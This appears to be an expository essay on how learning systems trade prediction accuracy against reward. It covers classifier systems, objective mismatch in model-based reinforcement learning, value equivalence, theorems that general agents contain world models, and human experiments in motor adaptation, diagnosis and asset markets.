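A designer can also decide what competition rewards. In the 1970s and 1980s the computer scientist John Holland developed classifier systems, programs that hold a population of simple rules of the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". The program regularly deletes weak rules and creates new ones by copying and recombining strong ones, so it needs a way to measure each rule's strength, even for rules that act long before any reward arrives.

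Holland's solution was the bucket brigade, named after a line of people passing buckets to a fire. In a simple version, the program finds the rules that match the current situation and calculates a bid for each, say a tenth of its strength. The rule with the highest bid acts. The program subtracts this bid from the rule's strength and adds it to the strength of the rule that acted one step earlier. The program adds any outside reward to the strength of the rule that just acted.

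Suppose a rule always earns a reward of 100. Its strength stops changing when it reaches 1,000, because its bid of 100 then equals the reward. The rule that always acts just before this one receives that bid of 100 each time, so its strength also approaches 1,000. Credit moves back one step at a time, and each rule's bid comes to equal the payoff that usually follows its use. This solves the credit problem much as the critic's estimates do in an actor-critic system.

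The difficulty comes from using the same number to decide which rules survive. Suppose two situations are equally common. Pressing left earns a reward of 100 in the first and nothing in the second, while pressing right earns 30 in the second and nothing in the first. The program has a general rule, "always press left", and a specific rule, "in the second situation, press right". The general rule earns 50 on average and the specific rule earns 30, so the general rule makes the higher bid in the second situation, and the program presses left and gets nothing. The program also makes more copies of the general rule, though only the specific rule is right in that situation.

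In *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995), Stewart Wilson separated the two uses. His program, XCS, stores a predicted payoff for each rule and a running estimate of the prediction's usual error. It chooses actions by predicted payoff, but chooses which rules to copy by accuracy. XCS therefore favours the specific rule, which predicts 30 and is always right, over the general rule, which predicts 50 and is off by 50 every time. A new rule for pressing left in the first situation that predicts 100 would also do well.

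Ranking by accuracy alone might fill the program with narrow rules that each cover a single case. Wilson prevented this by having rules compete to be copied mainly with others that match the same situation. If two rules are equally accurate, the more general one matches more often and so gets more chances to be copied. Wilson expected XCS to evolve rules that are as general as possible without losing accuracy, and his tests on logic puzzles and a simulated search for food supported this.

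Tim Kovacs later compared the two approaches in *Strength or Accuracy* (2004), using a version of XCS changed as little as possible to rank rules by reward. He found that over-general rules beat correct ones only when correct actions earn unequal rewards in different situations. If pressing right in the second situation also earned 100, the specific rule would earn 100 and the general rule 50, so ranking by reward would work. But in tasks with many steps, unequal rewards are almost unavoidable, because actions close to the goal lead to more reward than actions far from it.

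Because XCS ranks rules by accuracy, it keeps the rule "in the second situation, press left", which predicts a payoff of 0 with perfect accuracy. Kovacs points out that XCS therefore needs more rules than a program that ranks by payoff, which can delete the rules for bad actions and keep only those for good ones.

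## How accurate a model of the world does good action need?

Suppose a learner observes two independent quantities but has room to store only one. The first has a variance of 100 and doesn't affect the payoff. The second has a variance of 1 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The learner earns 1 if it goes right when the second quantity is positive or left when it is negative, and earns nothing otherwise. Its best guess for the quantity it doesn't store is that quantity's average, so the expected squared error of the guess is the quantity's variance.

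| Quantity stored | Expected squared error | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 100 | 1 |
| Neither | 101 | 0.5 |

A learner that minimises squared error stores the first quantity and then earns no more than it would by tossing a coin. Squared error measures average regret when every forecast is about the event the decisions depend on, but here almost all of the error is about something that no decision depends on.

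The conflict comes from the shortage of memory. Suppose both quantities follow a normal distribution and the learner can store part of each. Each extra bit of memory can at best cut the squared error for one quantity to a quarter of its previous value. The first bit reduces the error by 75 if the learner uses it on the first quantity and by 0.75 if it uses it on the second. If each bit goes where it reduces the error most, the first four go to the useless quantity and the fifth goes to the useful one. A learner with plenty of memory therefore ends up knowing both.

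The choice of units can also change what the learner stores. If the second quantity is a length in metres, recording it in centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000. The learner then stores the useful quantity, although the task has not changed.

### Training on likelihood, judging on reward

A program that plans needs a world model to predict what will follow from its actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program builds this model from experience. It collects data, fits the model to the data, uses the model to choose actions, and repeats the cycle. The two main steps have different aims:

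- fitting the model: maximise the sum of log p(next state | state, action) over the data
- choosing actions: maximise the total reward that the model predicts

The first aim is to maximize the log score of one-step predictions, also called the log-likelihood. This score doesn't depend on reward, so training on it doesn't teach the model which errors will mislead the planner. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name.

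The researchers used two standard simulations. In cartpole, a program moves a cart to balance a pole on top of it and can earn a reward of about 180 per trial. In half-cheetah, it makes a two-legged figure run. The researchers trained 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models. They then compared the reward the program earned using each model with how well that model predicted three kinds of data, as measured by likelihood.

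When the data came from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. This trend weakened as the data covered more of the possible states, and no clear trend remained when the data covered the whole range. This is probably because a program that balances the pole well stays in a small region of states, so its reward depends little on how well the model predicts what happens once the pole is falling.

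Reward also peaked before accuracy did when the researchers trained cartpole models on data from the whole range. It then fell, while the models' accuracy on held-out data was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the training data. Choosing the most accurate model would have meant passing over earlier ones that earned more reward.

Lambert and colleagues then tried to make a good model perform worse without making it less accurate. They started from a cartpole model with a reward of 176 and a log-likelihood of 4.827. A search program adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to find changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, and the likelihood rose slightly. The plans made with the two models looked almost the same except at one moment, when a small difference in the predictions led to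 a very different push.

This shows that accurate models can be bad for control, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because the search was designed to find such a model. The likelihood was computed on data that the program had collected while performing the task, so the harm to control did not depend on testing the model on irrelevant states.

To address this, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples close to an expert's path. In cartpole, this improved results when there was little data but made them more variable when there was a lot. Using data too close to the path also hurt, because the program then had no data on the states it reached after a small mistake. They acknowledge that the method has a more basic limitation, because it requires knowing the best path in advance, and a program that already had that path would have little left to learn.

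Weighting each example by its reward would avoid this requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expect it to work badly because reward is often highest near the goal. The model would learn to predict well near the goal but less well in the states on the way to it.

### How small errors add up

Researchers train models for accuracy because a theorem promises that it pays. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how wrong a model can be about the value of a policy, given the error in its one-step predictions. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a later version:

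error in value ≤ √2·γR√ε/(1 − γ)² + 2√2·γR√η/(1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward. The model's error, ε, is its average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth on the states and actions in the data, and η is an upper bound on the divergence between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count, which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The factor appears twice in the bound because the model can make an error at every step, and each error can affect all the reward that follows. If ten times as many steps count, the bound is therefore about a hundred times as large.

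Suppose a machine pays 1 a month until it breaks, and its chance of breaking each month is 1%, but a model predicts 2%. The machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.99γ), but under the model it is worth 1/(1 − 0.98γ). The policy being evaluated also collected the data, so the second term of the bound is zero.

| Discount factor | True value | Model's value | Error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
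| 0.99 | 50.3 | 33.6 | 16.7 | 554 |

The same small error in a probability makes the estimate 8% too low over the short horizon and 33% too low over the long one. The bound on the estimate's error grows even faster. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is 554, which guarantees nothing because a machine paying 1 a month can be worth at most 100.

The owner loses from an error in value only if it changes what she does. With a discount factor of 0.99, she would accept an offer of 40 for the machine and lose about 10, but she would correctly refuse an offer of 20. In general, if a model's value for every policy is within e of the truth, choosing the policy with the highest modeled value loses at most 2e compared with the best policy, because the model's value may be e too high for the chosen policy and e too low for the best one.

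The second term covers the risk of acting differently from the policy that collected the data. Wei and colleagues point out that keeping this term small conflicts with the purpose of learning, which is usually to find a better policy quickly. The first term may not reach zero either, because a model with limited capacity can remain inaccurate no matter how much data it has.

Planning can also make a model's errors worse. Suppose ten plans are equally good and the model is slightly wrong about each. The planner picks the plan that looks best, which is the one the model overrates most.

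The lemma is therefore compatible with the cartpole results. A perfect model allows perfect planning, but over long horizons the bound is so loose that likelihood can rise while reward falls. Wei and colleagues add that an ideal Bayesian agent, which tracked all its uncertainty about the model, would be right to learn one-step predictions. Tracking all that uncertainty generally takes too much computation.

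### Training a model for its use

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 studies that propose remedies and sorted them into four families. One family, distribution correction, compensates for differences between the data and the situations the policy will face. For example, if a model generates a sequence of events twice as often as it really occurs, the program gives the reward from that sequence half the weight. The weights for successive steps multiply, which makes estimates from long sequences unreliable. Twenty steps with a weight of 1.2 each have a combined weight of about 38, so one generated sequence can dominate the estimate.

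Control-as-inference treats model learning and action choice as one probability problem with a single objective. Differentiable planning traces the whole planning calculation to work out how a small change in the model would change the reward, then adjusts the model accordingly. Lambert and colleagues say that linking reward to the model this way solves the mismatch in theory but has proved hard to apply to complex systems. The fourth family, value equivalence, was the most common in the survey.

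Decision-focused learning applies the same idea to programs that predict numbers and then use them to solve an optimisation problem. For example, when the slot machines paid 5, 9 and 2, the player who predicted 7.1, 6.9 and 2 chose A and earned 4 less than she could have.

A decision-focused program trains on this loss of 4 instead of the squared error. Such a loss is hard to train on because a small change in the predictions usually leaves the choice, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The loss then doesn't indicate which way to adjust the predictions, so designers usually need a smoother substitute.

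### Models that are wrong in harmless ways

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define which errors a planner can ignore. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to every state. The Bellman update for a state s is:

T_π v(s) = average of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

The average covers the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. The actor-critic's calculation, 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, was one sample from such an average. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in the set.

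Suppose an action can lead to three states, A, B and C, which the program values at 10, 0 and 5. The reward is the same in each case.

| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |

The model wrongly gives C a probability of zero, so its log score becomes minus infinity the first time C occurs. But a planner that uses these values calculates 6 from both the model and the true probabilities, so the error does the planner no harm.

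A second function values B at 10 and the other two states at 0. Its true average is 3 and the model's is 4, so the model is no longer equivalent to the true one. The chances of the three states must add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third. Two suitable functions are enough to rule out every model except the true one.

Grimm and colleagues prove the general version. A world with 100 states and 4 actions has a table of 40,000 transition probabilities. If the set includes policies that between them try every action, each new independent function supplies 400 equations. Many tables are still possible after ten functions, but a hundred functions determine the whole table. A model that gives correct updates for every policy and every function must therefore be the true model.

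They also prove that even when one of the available models is value equivalent to the truth, training on likelihood can select one that is not, as with the learner that stores the wrong quantity.

The experiments limited the models' capacity and compared training for value equivalence with likelihood training on small navigation and ball-catching tasks. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies in every plotted comparison on these tasks, especially when capacity was tight. Some of these tests used the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which a real learner wouldn't know. But the method also did much better than likelihood training in cartpole and the catching task when it used functions the agent could represent, which doesn't require that knowledge.

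In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) found a weaker requirement, under which the model only has to give each policy in a set its correct long-run value. Many imperfect models can meet this requirement even when the set includes all policies, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. For example, in a video game with a moving background that doesn't affect the score, the model can predict any background.

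MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari video games, learns a model of this general kind. The model predicts rewards, values and moves, but does not have to reproduce the next screen. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero performed better than similar programs because its training covers many policies and many functions. In 2021 they argued that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces an upper limit on its error in proper value equivalence. They modified MuZero on this basis, and the new version did slightly better on Atari games.

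These results show what MuZero is trained to do, but not how close its finished model comes to value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving even one policy out of the set can break the guarantee if that policy is the only optimal one, because the model may then underestimate its value. MuZero trains on sequences of actions from its current policy, so theory alone doesn't guarantee that its model is reliable for much better policies that it hasn't tried.

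### Testing world models by acting with them

Researchers also use the term "world model" for programs that generate video of what a robot would see. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. An open-loop test compares the generated video with a standard of quality. In a closed-loop test, the agent uses the model to choose an action, takes it, observes the result and plans again. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that closed-loop tests are more demanding because small errors can accumulate until the robot loses control.

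*World-in-World* (2025) tested a range of video models in four closed-loop environments and ranked them mainly by how often the agent completed its task. Controllability, or how well the video follows the action the agent is considering, mattered more for success than how good the video looked. Extra training on recordings of actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator. Agents did substantially better when the models had more computing time during planning.

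*WorldArena* (2026) found a similar split. The commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored highest for visual quality but gained little on measures specific to robots. Models built for robots, such as CtrlWorld, were better at keeping objects consistent and following the right path. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) concludes that such results cast doubt on the assumption that better scores on standard measures of video quality mean a better simulator. It also describes RoboWM-Bench, which extracts the robot's movements from a generated video and checks whether they work when carried out physically.

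However, visual quality is only loosely related to accuracy. A video can look realistic while showing a cup moving left when the robot would push it right. Controllability is a kind of accuracy, since it concerns what would follow from a particular action. These tests are therefore evidence against judging models by appearance, but they don't show that a robot can do without accurate predictions about the consequences of its actions.

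Kearney, Koop and Pilarski describe a case in which the worse predictor has the lower error. An agent predicts a discounted average of the next values of a signal that switches between 0 and 1, such as whether the agent is touching a wall. This average starts to rise just before the signal does. The worse estimator repeats the signal's latest value. The better one rises and falls in advance, but it gets the size slightly wrong and has the higher error.

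Suppose the signal stays at 1 for 50 steps and then at 0 for 50 steps, with a discount factor of 0.3. The estimator that repeats the signal is almost exactly right except around each change, so its squared errors add up to about 2.2 over 100 steps. The other estimator anticipates every change but is always off by 0.2, so its squared errors add up to 4. Yet the agent can use only the second estimator to avoid a collision, because the first estimator's output changes only after the collision has happened.

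The result depends on counting all moments equally. One step before the signal rises, when a warning would be useful, the first estimator is off by 1 and the second by 0.2. A measure that gave most weight to those moments would rank the second estimator higher, just as a scoring rule that matched the factory owner's repair costs ranked the forecast that was better for her higher.

In a Minecraft test, an agent moved around a walled pen 30 blocks wide and learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One predictor used 100 randomly chosen pixels from the agent's view. The other had a single constant input, so it could predict a touch only when the agent was already touching a wall. Over 250,000 steps, averaged over 30 runs, the useless constant-input predictor had the lower error on a measure called RUPEE.

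The agent then used each touch prediction to learn what it would touch if it turned left or right. Kearney and colleagues report that the predictions built on the useless predictor were very inaccurate, although RUPEE barely distinguished them from the better ones.

The Minecraft result is weaker evidence than the thought experiment. RUPEE estimates how much a predictor still has to learn given its inputs, and Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that a good score does not imply accuracy. A predictor with one constant input soon learns the little it can, so it gets a good score. The result therefore shows the danger of using a poor substitute for accuracy, but not that the more accurate prediction was less useful. Kearney and colleagues recommend also examining the learning process to check whether a predictor relies on inputs relevant to what it predicts.

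### What adaptable agents must know

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems showing that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of tasks without having learned an accurate model of the world, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. This counts against an argument the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in 1991, which programs that learn policies directly from reward seem to support. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it observes, without representing the world internally.

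Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes has learned a causal model of that environment. They consider what the agent would do under different changes and note where its decision switches.

Suppose an outsider knows that the factory owner should repair her machine whenever its chance of failure exceeds 0.1, but doesn't know the actual chance, which is 0.15. He asks whether she would repair it if someone had already made it safe with probability q, for different values of q. The chance of failure would then be (1 − q) × 0.15, which stays above 0.1 until q reaches 1/3. If she always makes the best choice, she stops repairing at that point, and he can calculate the original chance as 0.1/(1 − 1/3) = 0.15.

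If her choices are only nearly optimal, the outsider learns the chance approximately. She loses 10 if there is a failure, so if she tolerates a regret of 0.1, she may switch when the chance of failure is anywhere between 0.09 and 0.11. His estimate then falls between about 0.136 and 0.167. Halving her regret roughly halves his error, and Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error is proportional to the regret when the regret is small.

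The same method reveals causes. Suppose a hot bearing makes the machine fail and also makes a temperature gauge read high. If a visitor moves the gauge's needle by hand, the owner should ignore the new reading, but if the visitor cools the bearing, she should reconsider the repair. An owner who knew only that high readings and failures occur together would get the first case wrong.

An observer who knows the best policies for all such changes and mixtures of them can recover the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility. The theorem covers almost all decision problems of a certain kind. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable affects utility without ever changing its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a nearly correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

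The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to perform well under every one of these changes, including changes to variables it can't observe, and it has a separate policy for each change, as if someone had told it what was different. Its decision also must not affect its utility by altering the environment. This last condition allows forecasting and classification but excludes most tasks with a series of actions.

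In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that take many actions in a fixed environment but pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

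An observer can again extract the probabilities from the agent's choices, this time with either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with a chance of 0.3, which the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the agent to press the button 100 times and to commit in advance to the lamp lighting either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, so the observer can infer that the chance is about 0.3.

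The agent may be wrong near the switch without failing much more often, because both results are then about equally likely. Longer goals make the estimate more precise. The number of times the lamp lights typically varies by about 4.6 in 100 presses, or 4.6% of the presses, but by only 0.46% of the presses in 10,000. If P is the true chance of a transition from one state to another, the error in the recovered chance is at most:

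√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this limit for a transition with a true chance of 0.5.

| Failure rate δ | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.071 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals with about a thousand steps must still have learned the probability of an event fairly precisely. Rare events are an exception. If an event's true chance is 0.001, an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals with about a hundred steps (δ = 0.1, n = 101) can still misjudge that chance by up to about 0.005, several times the chance itself, so it may treat the event as impossible.

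An agent that cares only about the next step can act well without an accurate model of the world. If the goal is to light a lamp immediately, the agent should press the button that is more likely to light it, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices place no limits on any single transition probability, though those choices can show which of two actions is better.

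The researchers trained agents on increasing amounts of experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then extracted a model from each agent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater length n. This suggests that the result doesn't require agents to be competent at every goal, although the environment was tiny compared with any real one.

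The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the world's probabilities, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem's conditions. The agent may also know more than its choices reveal, for instance if it has a good model but plans badly.

The 2025 proof doesn't cover agents that can't observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to these agents and to agents that choose partly at random. It also proves that agents can be less general than the original theorem required and still contain enough information to compute a world model.

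### More goals leave less to ignore

These theorems are consistent with proper value equivalence, under which a model can be completely wrong about a game's background and still lead to the best policy. The requirements on the model differ because the agents have different tasks. Grimm and colleagues consider a single reward that the background doesn't affect. The agent in the 2025 theorem must be able to reach any state on request, including one in which the background is blue, so it can't ignore the background.

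Value equivalence leads to the same conclusion as the range of rewards widens. For a fixed policy, a state's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in all possible future states, and the weights depend only on the discount factor and the transition probabilities. If a model gives correct values for every possible reward, its weights must all be correct, and we can recover the transition probabilities from them. A model that has to work for every policy and every reward must therefore have the true transition probabilities. The two results cover opposite extremes, an agent with a single purpose and an agent with every possible purpose.

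The 2024 theorem falls between these extremes because it holds the agent's utility fixed while the environment varies. It requires a correct model only of the variables that affect utility, so even a perfectly adaptable agent could leave out the useless quantity with a variance of 100.

For variables that do matter, adapting to change requires a more accurate model than value equivalence does. The model that treated C as impossible got the right average value of 6 because its errors cancelled out. Suppose the environment changes so that every C becomes an A. The true average rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7, but the model's average stays at 6. An agent using this model would wrongly prefer an alternative worth 6.5.

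Lambert and colleagues' cartpole experiments are a modest practical example of this. The researchers took models trained to balance the pole at one position and used them to balance it elsewhere. The models worked well for nearby positions but worse for distant ones, where they had little training data. A model that is accurate only around one task is enough for that task, but each new goal makes more of its errors matter. Similarly, extra goals favoured accurate perception in Berke and colleagues' simulations of evolution.

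Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. An owner who only has to pursue new goals needs to know how likely each combination of bearing temperature and gauge reading is after each action. If someone moves the gauge's needle, she also needs to know which of the two causes the other.

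## Do people learn from errors and from rewards separately?

People can keep correcting an error even when the correction makes their results worse. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) asked people to turn their wrist to move a cursor from the centre of a ring to one of eight targets, spaced 45 degrees apart. After some ordinary practice, the experimenters rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees counterclockwise, so a movement towards one target took the cursor to the next.

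After one group had missed twice, the experimenters told them what had changed and how to counter it, by aiming at the neighbouring target on the clockwise side. Their errors fell at once to nearly zero. But as they continued, the cursor drifted off the target and towards the neighbour they were aiming at. Afterwards, they all said they were frustrated at getting worse, and none understood what they were doing wrong.

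Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute the drift to an automatic process that compares where the cursor is expected to go with where it goes. Someone who aims at the neighbouring target expects to see the cursor there, but sees it 45 degrees away, on the target she wants to hit. The automatic process treats this gap as an error and shifts her reach further clockwise.

Taylor and Ivry (2011) modeled this explanation mathematically in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*. The table shows what happens if the person never changes her aim and the automatic process removes 2% of the gap after each movement, a rate they use in a simulation.

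| Movements made | Gap between aim and cursor | Gap between target and cursor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 0° |
| 10 | 36.8° | 8.2° |
| 50 | 16.4° | 28.6° |
| 200 | 0.8° | 44.2° |

The two gaps always add up to 45 degrees, so reducing the first by one degree increases the second by one degree, and only the second matters for hitting the target.

Further tests showed that the participants' movements had changed. When told to aim straight at the target with the rotation still on, they missed by 19 degrees instead of 45. When the rotation ended, they missed in the other direction, at first by 18.5 degrees. Using the same aiming strategy without any rotation left no such aftereffect.

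### What people do about the drift

Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded that the automatic process overrides a deliberate strategy. Taylor and Ivry ran the experiment for 320 movements, about four times as long, and found that people eventually counteract the automatic process. They also varied whether participants could see the neighbouring circles that served as aiming points.

| Aiming points | Largest drift | Drift at the end | Aftereffect |
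|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 14.8° | 0.3° | 19.2° |
| Visible until the hand moved | 10.0° | 5.9° | 10.4° |
| Never visible | 3.2° | 1.0° | 6.8° |

Without a visible aiming point, people are less sure where the cursor should have gone, which probably weakens the automatic correction. The first group was back on target by the end, and the aftereffect shows that the automatic process had turned their hands by about 19 degrees. They must therefore have been aiming only about 26 degrees clockwise instead of 45. A few participants reported aiming between the two circles.

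On this account, people use two error signals. The gap between aim and cursor drives the automatic process, and people judge from the gap between target and cursor when to change their aim. In later experiments, people who had received no instructions showed the same combination. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, found that the automatic process levelled off even with five days of practice, so it does not take over from deliberate aiming.

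Mazzoni and Krakauer found that people with and without the strategy learned similar amounts over the first 24 movements, but by the end the group without a strategy had learned significantly more. Some accounts overstate this result. *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* treats it as strong evidence for a distinct automatic learning system, partly on the grounds that both groups learned the same amount. The same review describes a later experiment by Benson and colleagues in which using a strategy reduced automatic learning throughout.

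### Average errors and frequent hits

Both gaps in the rotation experiments have a direction, so they are error-based feedback rather than rewards, and the experiments show a conflict between two errors. Cashaback and colleagues built a task in which learning from errors and learning from rewards lead people to aim at different places.

In their second experiment, 90 people each made 500 reaches towards a target 14 mm wide, without seeing their arm. The computer shifted the cursor sideways from the hand's true position. It shifted it 14 mm to one side on 60% of reaches, 14 mm to the other side on 20%, and not at all on the remaining 20%. The average shift was therefore 5.6 mm, but the most common shift was 14 mm. For someone with a perfectly steady hand, correcting for one or the other has these results:

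| Correction | Average squared error (mm²) | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 mm (the mean) | 125 | 20% |
| 14 mm (the mode) | 196 | 60% |

Correcting for the mode hits the target three times as often, but its squared error is higher because its occasional misses are so large. People's hands are unsteady, which brings the best correction for squared error and the best correction for hits closer together. Cashaback and colleagues calculated that a correction of 5.4 mm would minimise squared error and one of 10.7 mm would maximise hits.

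One group saw a dot where the cursor passed the target. A second group saw no dot, but when they hit the target, it doubled in size, a pleasant sound played, and they earned two Canadian cents. A third group got both kinds of feedback.

The group that saw only the dot corrected by about the amount that minimises squared error. The group that received only rewards corrected by more, close to the amount that maximises hits (95% interval for the average, 7.1 to 10.8 mm). The group with both kept minimising squared error, like the group with only the dot, although this got them fewer hits and less money.

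The reward group's result is less clear for individuals. The best correction depends on how unsteady a person's hand is, but Cashaback and colleagues found no relation between unsteadiness and the corrections people made. The group average could therefore be near the best value even if not everyone found their own best aim.

People do not always put reducing errors ahead of earning rewards. In earlier experiments by Trommershäuser and colleagues, people touched a screen that showed a rewarding area overlapping a penalty area. They could see where they touched, and they still learned to aim where they would earn the most. Cashaback and colleagues suggest that people could work out a good aim deliberately because the areas were visible and stayed in place. In their own task, the shifts were small and random, and participants were probably not aware of adjusting to them.

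### Giving up accuracy for points

People also care about being right when they sort things into categories, even if they know that making more mistakes can earn them more overall. Two psychologists at the University of Texas had students diagnose imaginary patients with one of two diseases, A or B. The height of a bar stood for a test result, and the two diseases produced overlapping ranges. A correct diagnosis of A earned 3 points, a correct diagnosis of B earned 1, and a mistake earned nothing.

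With these payoffs, the best-paying rule is to diagnose B only if the bar is at least three times as likely under B as under A. In the harder version of the task, a bar of average height for B is only 1.65 times as likely under B as under A, so the student should still diagnose A. The table compares the most accurate rule with the best-paying rule over 120 patients.

| Version | Most accurate rule | Best-paying rule |
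|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% correct, 166 points | 61% correct, 186 points |
| Easy | 86% correct, 206 points | 83% correct, 212 points |

In such experiments, people usually set their cut-off somewhere between the two rules, even when their pay depends only on points. The "competition between reward and accuracy" hypothesis says that they want points but also want to be right. It treats the cut-off as a weighted average:

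cut-off = w × (most accurate cut-off) + (1 − w) × (cut-off the person believes pays best)

A weight w of 0 means that only points matter, and a weight of 1 means that only accuracy does.

The rival "flat-maxima" hypothesis is that people move their cut-off as long as they notice their earnings improving, and that near the best cut-off earnings improve very little. It doesn't assume that people want to be right. In the hard version, someone who has moved 60% of the way from the most accurate cut-off to the one that earns the most points earns about 184 points. Going the rest of the way would add only two or three points over 120 patients, so she may never discover that she should.

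The psychologists tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the feedback. The usual display shows how many points the correct diagnosis would have earned, so every mistake looks like a loss, even one that the highest-scoring rule would make. The alternative display shows how many points the highest-scoring rule, or "optimal classifier", earned on that patient, which is sometimes zero. If people are too concerned about being right, the alternative display should help them accept the mistakes that come with earning the most points overall. Under the flat-maxima hypothesis, there is no obvious reason for the new display to help, because a given cut-off earns the same number of points with either display.

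In the first experiment, with 140 students, the two display groups performed similarly at first. The optimal-classifier group then did better, and the difference was statistically significant in a final block without feedback. In the second experiment, eight people tried every condition and did better with the optimal-classifier display, mainly in the hard version. The flat-maxima hypothesis alone best fit 9 of the 16 sets of results from the first half of training. In the second half, a combination of both hypotheses best fit 12 of the 16, and the estimated weight on accuracy was lower with the optimal-classifier display.

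This supports the idea that people value being right for its own sake, but eight people is a small sample and there is another possible explanation. A student who knows her own diagnosis and both scores can always work out which disease the optimal classifier chose. For instance, if she scored 0 with B and the classifier scored 3, it chose A. The new display thus tells her what she should have done, which is error-based feedback on her choice. She may have improved because she got better feedback, not because she cared less about accuracy.

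### Forecasters and traders in the same market

A group can do badly even when the same behaviour would earn its members the most from both forecasting and trading. In *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments*, Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2017) put 144 people into 24 markets of six, each of which ran for 50 rounds. The asset paid a dividend of 3.3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so the asset's fundamental value was 3.3/0.05 = 66.

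Eight markets used each of three versions of the task:

- In the forecasting version, participants predicted the next price and earned more the smaller their squared error. A computer program turned each forecast into the best trade for someone who believed it.
- In the trading version, participants chose how much to buy or sell and earned more the more profitable the trade, less a penalty for large positions.
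- In the mixed version, they did both, and a coin toss at the end decided which task counted for their pay.

Bao and colleagues chose the payments so that a rational participant would behave the same way in every version. Let r be the return on one unit of the asset, which is the next price plus 3.3 minus 1.05 times the current price. A trader who holds z units earns 800 + 40(zr − 3z²) points. Her best trade is a sixth of the return she expects, and substituting this into the formula gives:

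payment = 800 + (10/3) × (r² − squared forecast error)

If her trades hardly affect the price, she can't control r², so she earns the most by forecasting as accurately as possible. This is a bet matched to squared error, like the matched bets in prediction markets.

The results differed greatly between the versions. The table shows how far prices were from 66 on average, as a percentage of 66.

| Version | Average distance from 66 | Lowest and highest market |
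|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 9.5% | 4.2% and 18.0% |
| Trading | 24.7% | 16.6% and 34.5% |
| Mixed | 36.0% | 7.3% and 120.7% |

In the most extreme mixed market, the price rose and crashed repeatedly, reaching 225, more than three times the fundamental value. Without that market, the average for the mixed version would be 23.9%, about the same as for trading. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prices are less stable when people choose their own trades, but weaker evidence that doing both tasks is worse than trading alone.

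Most people in the mixed version did not make the best trade given their own forecast. Forecasts within a market were usually similar while trades varied widely, so much of the problem arose when people turned forecasts into trades. People in the mixed version also forecast differently. They relied almost entirely on the latest price and followed trends more aggressively, whereas participants in the forecasting version gave some weight to their own previous forecast.

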